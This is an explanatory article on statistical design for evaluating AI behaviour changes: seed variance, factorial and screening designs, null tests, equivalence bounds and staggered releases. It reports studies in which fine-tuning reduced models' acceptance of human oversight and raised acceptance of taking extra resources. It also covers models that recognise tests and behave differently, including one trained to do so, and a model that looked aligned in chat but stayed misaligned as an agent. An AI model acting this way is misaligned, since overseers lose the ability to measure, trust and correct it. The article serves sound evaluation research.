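Two models trained on the same data can behave differently because training starts from random values and presents the examples in random order. A number called the seed controls this randomness. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training method, and invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

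They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version. But the language in which the model reasoned hardly varied between the three runs, so the number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the behaviour.

Asking more questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If its standard deviation is 3 points, comparing one run at each of two doses can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 12 points. Three runs at each dose reduce this limit to about 7. The real limits are slightly higher, because the evaluator also has to estimate the standard deviation, and three runs are too few to do this precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's estimate from three runs was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

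#### Scoring and settings

Judges may score an answer differently if they know which model produced it. Both of Kaplan's studies hid each answer's source from the AI judges. An evaluator should also mix answers from all doses and score them in one batch, so that an update to the judge can't coincide with a change of dose.

Averaging several behaviours can hide a large change in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour, and training on harmful advice lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But acceptable replies about taking extra resources fell by about 18 points, and acceptance of human oversight fell by about 16. Kaplan then wrote new questions on these two subjects, and the fall for extra resources was 12 points. Some shrinkage was likely, because chance probably inflates the first result for a behaviour picked for its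 large effect, and retesting on new questions corrects for this.

The evaluator should test each model in every run-time setting customers will use, since reasoning hid most of the change in Kaplan's model at many doses. The setting also includes how the study treats unfinished answers. Kaplan's main experiments discarded replies that ran out of space and asked the question again. This happened at least once on 30% of questions with the benign control and 40% with the fully harmful model. Kaplan suspects that discarding these replies hid some of the change, because the longest reasoning seemed to show more of it.

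Results for the unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Running all the models on the same server, in mixed order, prevents differences like this from looking like effects of dose.

### Testing two changes together

Suppose the company also plans to add a line to the system prompt. The table shows the rate of harmful replies in each of the four possible versions, where A is the new training data and B is the new line.

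| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 2% | 3% |
| With A | 3% | 11% |

Each change alone adds 1 percentage point, and both together add 9, so the interaction is 9 − 1 − 1 = 7 points. Someone who tests the changes one at a time never measures the version with both changes and would predict a rate of 4% for it. Measuring the other three versions more precisely wouldn't reveal the interaction. Adding the effects in log-odds wouldn't either, since that predicts only 4.5%.

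A developer who releases A first and then tests B on the new version would see the rate rise from 3% to 11%, but might wrongly conclude that B is harmful by itself. A two-by-two factorial design, which tests all four versions, avoids both mistakes. The reports on GPT-4o and Claude Code don't include this comparison.

However, interactions are harder to measure than differences between two versions. If each of the four rates has an independent standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.5 points, the difference between two versions has a standard error of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1. The interaction uses all four rates, so its standard error is 2 × 1.5, or 3. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the difference takes twice as many questions, and a study with these standard errors would miss the 7-point interaction about a third of the time.

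*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) compares an interaction with a main effect, which is the average effect of A with and without B. With the same data, the standard error is twice as large for the interaction as for the main effect. If the interaction is also half as large, the study needs 4², or 16, times as much data to detect it as easily. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When it did detect the interaction, it would overestimate its size more than threefold on average.

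The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half as large as the main effect. In the company's case, A's average effect is 4.5 points and the interaction is 7, so estimating the interaction takes only about 1.7 times as much data as estimating A's average effect. Large interactions are the most likely to cause trouble after a release and the easiest to find.

### A baseline that counts twice

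Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested whether the effects of prompt instructions add up. They gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems. If the separate effects of the structured format JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency added up, it would have solved 85.4% with all three. It solved 73.2%, so the interaction was −12.2 percentage points.

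On GPT-4o-mini, all eight combinations of three instructions did worse than predicted, by an average of 7.6 points. The average shortfall on GPT-4o was 4.2 points, while two GPT-4.1 models did slightly better than predicted. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that some model families handle combined instructions badly.

This conclusion depends heavily on the result for the plain prompt. With three instructions, the calculation is

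interaction = combined result − sum of the three separate results + 2 × plain result

If the plain result is too low by some amount, all eight interactions are too low by twice that amount. GPT-4o-mini's plain result of 73.8% was 4.3 points below its average over the nine prompts that didn't require a format. Using that average as the baseline would raise every interaction by 8.6 points and change the average interaction from −7.6 to +1.0. The same substitution would change GPT-4o's average interaction from −4.2 to +4.4.

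The plain prompt may really have been worse. If so, the interaction is real, and it could mean that almost any extra instruction helped these models but a second or third added little. Either way, the eight results don't independently confirm each other, and Jadhav and colleagues give no intervals for them.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by measuring the baseline more thoroughly than the other versions, using several neutral wordings or repeated samples. In Kaplan's earlier study, a weak answer from the unmodified model made every method look better on that question, which made the methods' scores correlate. Averaging the scores of two samples from the unmodified model cut this correlation from 0.49 to 0.12.

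### Screening many changes

Testing every combination of five changes takes 32 versions, and ten changes take 1,024. Screening designs test only a small, balanced selection of these versions. pyDOE's *Plackett-Burman Designs* describes a design that estimates the separate effects of up to 11 changes from 12 runs.

Testing only some combinations of changes can make their effects impossible to separate. Suppose an evaluator tests three changes with four runs: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together. The estimate for C compares the two runs that include it with the two that don't. The interaction between A and B contributes to the same difference, so the estimate combines both effects, and repeating the runs cannot separate them. In Plackett-Burman designs, interactions between pairs of changes can similarly distort the estimated effect of each change.

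Testing more of the possible combinations of changes reduces ambiguity about which changes caused an effect. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model, training 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice each. These 16 combinations are enough to separate the effects of single changes from interactions between pairs, but the estimate for each pair's interaction also includes any interaction among the other three changes.

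The effects of the main improvements were mostly additive. The largest interaction estimate was between the Muon training algorithm and a "hybrid" design that replaces some of the model's attention layers. If we ignore three-way interactions, Muon reduced the model's prediction error by about 0.063 with ordinary attention and 0.038 with the hybrid. An extra gate in the attention layers reduced the error by 0.019 when added alone to the original model but had almost no average effect across the 16 combinations, so testing it alone would have made it look more useful than it was.

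Training each version twice also improved the estimate of noise. With one run per version, Sengupta had to infer the noise from the spread of the estimated effects, and the result was about six times too high. Only three of the five changes had effects that stood out from the noise at that level. With two runs per version, a fourth change and several interactions also had detectable effects.

After screening, an evaluator can run a full factorial design on the two or three changes that seem to matter most. Screening could miss a change that does harm in one context and an equal amount of good in another, because its average effect is zero. The factorial design should therefore also include any change that people have a specific reason to worry about, even if screening finds no effect.

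### Telling a change from noise

As a null test, Kaplan had each of 40 model versions answer every question about extra resources twice, then compared the two sets of answers. The two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as we would expect by chance. If it had excluded zero in ten cases, the intervals would have been too narrow or the procedure faulty.

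This null test compares a trained model with itself, so it doesn't include differences between training runs. To measure those, an evaluator can train two models on the same data with different seeds and compare them in the same way.

Asking every model the same questions reduces noise in the comparison, because some questions tend to get bad answers from any model. If two models' results have a correlation of 0.75 across questions, using the same questions for both halves the standard error of the difference, so the evaluator needs only a quarter as many questions for the same precision.

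Rewording a question provides less information than adding a new one. Kaplan used 30 questions on each of two subjects, with six wordings of each question. Answers to different wordings of the same question tended to agree, which made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large as it would have been with independent questions. Kaplan therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, keeping all six wordings of each together.

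The minimum detectable change is 2.8 standard errors. A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to pass that mark, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8. The table gives some of Kaplan's values in percentage points.

| Comparison | Extra resources | Oversight | Harmful requests |
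|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful data against benign control | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful data against benign control | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: benign control against unmodified model | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama: benign control against unmodified model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many questions. Kaplan would need 120 questions instead of 30 to reduce the minimum detectable change from the 8.0 in the table to 4.0. A better AI judge would help much less, because the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise. These values describe particular trained models and leave out variation between training runs.

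A more precise test isn't always more likely to find a problem. Kaplan's measurements were most precise with reasoning on, when nearly all answers were acceptable, but the 75% dose moved the result by only about one standard error there, compared with more than six with reasoning off. Questions on which the model starts well away from 0% and 100% leave more room for a change to show.

Measuring changes in rare behaviours requires far more data. Telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. A common test for emergent misalignment uses thousands of replies to the same eight questions. Those replies are much less informative than 4,000 independent ones.

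### What "no change found" rules out

A result can fail to reach significance because the change is small or because the test is imprecise. An equivalence bound separates these cases by giving the largest change, in either direction, that is compatible with the data. The evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change and takes the end further from zero as the bound. The interval is 90% because the evaluator tests each direction separately at the 5% level.

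Kaplan didn't detect a change in acceptable replies in either of these comparisons:

| Comparison with benign control | Measured change | 90% interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% harmful data, reasoning on | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | 2.9 points |
| 25% harmful data, reasoning off | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | 9.2 points |

If the company could tolerate a change of up to 5 points, the first result would be reassuring, at least for that model with reasoning on. The second would not, because the true fall could be 9 points. The company should set its limit before seeing the data, so that it isn't tempted to choose one the result happens to meet. Kaplan set a limit in advance in the earlier study but not in this one.

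If a behaviour never appears in n independent attempts, its true rate is probably below 3/n. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that an unmodified model reasoned in Greek on none of 1,000 Greek questions, so the rate was probably below 0.3%. If 50 attempts produced no harmful replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

### Effects that unfold over time

To find an effect that grows, fades or appears late, the evaluator has to test the changed system and its control repeatedly, on the same dates or after the same amount of training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested copies of models saved throughout fine-tuning and found that misalignment appeared late.

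Testing after more rounds of training can be an easier way to reveal feedback than measuring more precisely. If a one-point shift either grows or shrinks by a tenth with each round, a test that detects only changes of at least 5 points can't distinguish the two cases after one round, but it can after twenty. The company would need to run those rounds on a private copy so that customers aren't exposed to the shift if it grows.

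#### Rising doses

The FDA guideline warns against drawing simple conclusions from studies that raise each patient's dose step by step. Patients may improve over time regardless of dose, which makes the later, higher doses look more effective than they are. Side effects often appear early and then fade, which makes the early, low doses look more harmful than they are.

If an evaluator keeps training one model on data with a rising share of unchecked answers, the result at 50% also reflects the earlier training at 10% and 25%. Kaplan avoided this problem by training a separate copy of the original model for each dose.

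If the company plans to raise the share of unchecked answers gradually, the evaluator should also train one model that way and compare it with a model that gets the 50% mixture from the start. Both models should get the same total amount of training and the same number of unchecked answers. A difference in their behaviour would show that the order of the training data matters as well as the number of unchecked answers.

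#### Reversal and order

In a reversal design, the evaluator introduces a change, removes it and then introduces it again. If the behaviour appears and disappears with the change, an unrelated event is an unlikely cause. This works well for prompts and settings, which the evaluator can restore exactly.

An evaluator can't simply remove training data from a trained model, so they have to train it further on corrective data. A second copy should be trained on neutral text as a control. It is also worth training the model on the original data again afterwards, because Huang and colleagues found that models whose behaviour had returned to normal could relearn the bad behaviour faster.

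Testing for order effects requires at least two models, one trained on dataset A and then dataset B, the other on B and then A. Comparing them with a third model, trained on a shuffled mixture of both, shows whether separating the datasets matters. Each version needs several seeds, because a seed affects the result partly by changing how the examples are shuffled.

Five changes can be applied in 120 orders, but five carefully chosen orders are enough to put each change in every position once. Comparing them can show whether a change has more effect when it comes last. They don't include every case of one change directly following another, so an interaction that depends on a particular change coming right after another could go unnoticed.

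#### Staggered release

A company can release a change to different groups of users at different times. In the invented example below, the company assigns users to groups at random, and group 3 doesn't get the change during the study. The table shows the rate of harmful replies.

| | Group 1 (change from week 2) | Group 2 (change from week 3) | Group 3 (no change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
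| Week 2 | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Week 3 | 11% | 9% | 7% |

A before-and-after comparison of group 1 gives an increase of 6 points, but the rate also rose by 2 points in group 3, which hasn't had the change, so the change caused only 4 of those points. The effect also grows with time. In week 3, group 2 is 2 points above group 3 after one week with the change, while group 1 is 4 points above it after two weeks. News, holidays and updates that reach everyone can't explain those differences.

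The design fails if the groups affect each other. If a chatbot posts in public, or all the groups' conversations go into the same training data, the change can reach group 3 indirectly, and the measured effect will usually be too small. To study this feedback, the company needs separate copies of the system, each learning only from its own users.

### What these designs can't remove

An evaluator can only guess at the curve between and beyond the tested doses, however many there are. A smooth curve through five points can miss a narrow peak. Even a series that reaches 100% flawed data covers only one dataset size, so Kaplan's results with 6,000 answers don't show what would happen with 60,000.

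Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model recognises tests equally often before and after a change, and this improves its behaviour equally both times, the comparison can still be accurate. The comparison is more likely to mislead when the change affects how often the model recognises a test or how it responds when it does.

In Kaplan's study, AI judges rated the questions about 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. Among the questions about extra resources, the most test-like showed neither more nor less change than the others. The unmodified model and those trained on medical advice mentioned being tested in their reasoning on 11% to 15% of questions. After training on risky financial advice, the figure was 34%, so an intervention can considerably change a model's awareness of being tested.

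This evidence is somewhat reassuring for small models that change by accident, but we can learn little from it about a capable model that hides its behaviour on purpose. Kaplan cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentions of testing had little effect on behaviour. Kaplan also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

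A test is harder to recognise when it mixes in unpredictable questions from real users and includes realistic tasks as well as conversation. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a model look aligned in chat but left it misaligned when working as an agent. Adding more chat questions wouldn't have revealed this misalignment.

Compute limits every other design choice. Five doses with three seeds each take 15 training runs, and repeating them with a second change to the training data brings the total to 30. Varying prompts and run-time settings adds replies but no training runs. Testing 15 models on Kaplan's 180 questions and rewordings for one subject, twice with reasoning on and twice with it off, takes 10,800 replies.

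An evaluator on a small budget should keep the controls that need no training: a recorded prediction, judges who don't know the condition, paired questions, a null test, and tests with reasoning on and off. If the company can afford only two training runs, one should use the planned dose and the other the benign control. Without that control, the evaluator can't tell whether the unchecked answers or the fine-tuning itself caused the change, however precise the result.

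With four runs, the company should repeat both of the first two with new seeds, because a difference between two single runs may be due to randomness in training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos advise checking this variation before comparing any versions. The company can postpone testing middle doses if it has no plans to use them, but it should then test again before raising the share of unchecked answers.
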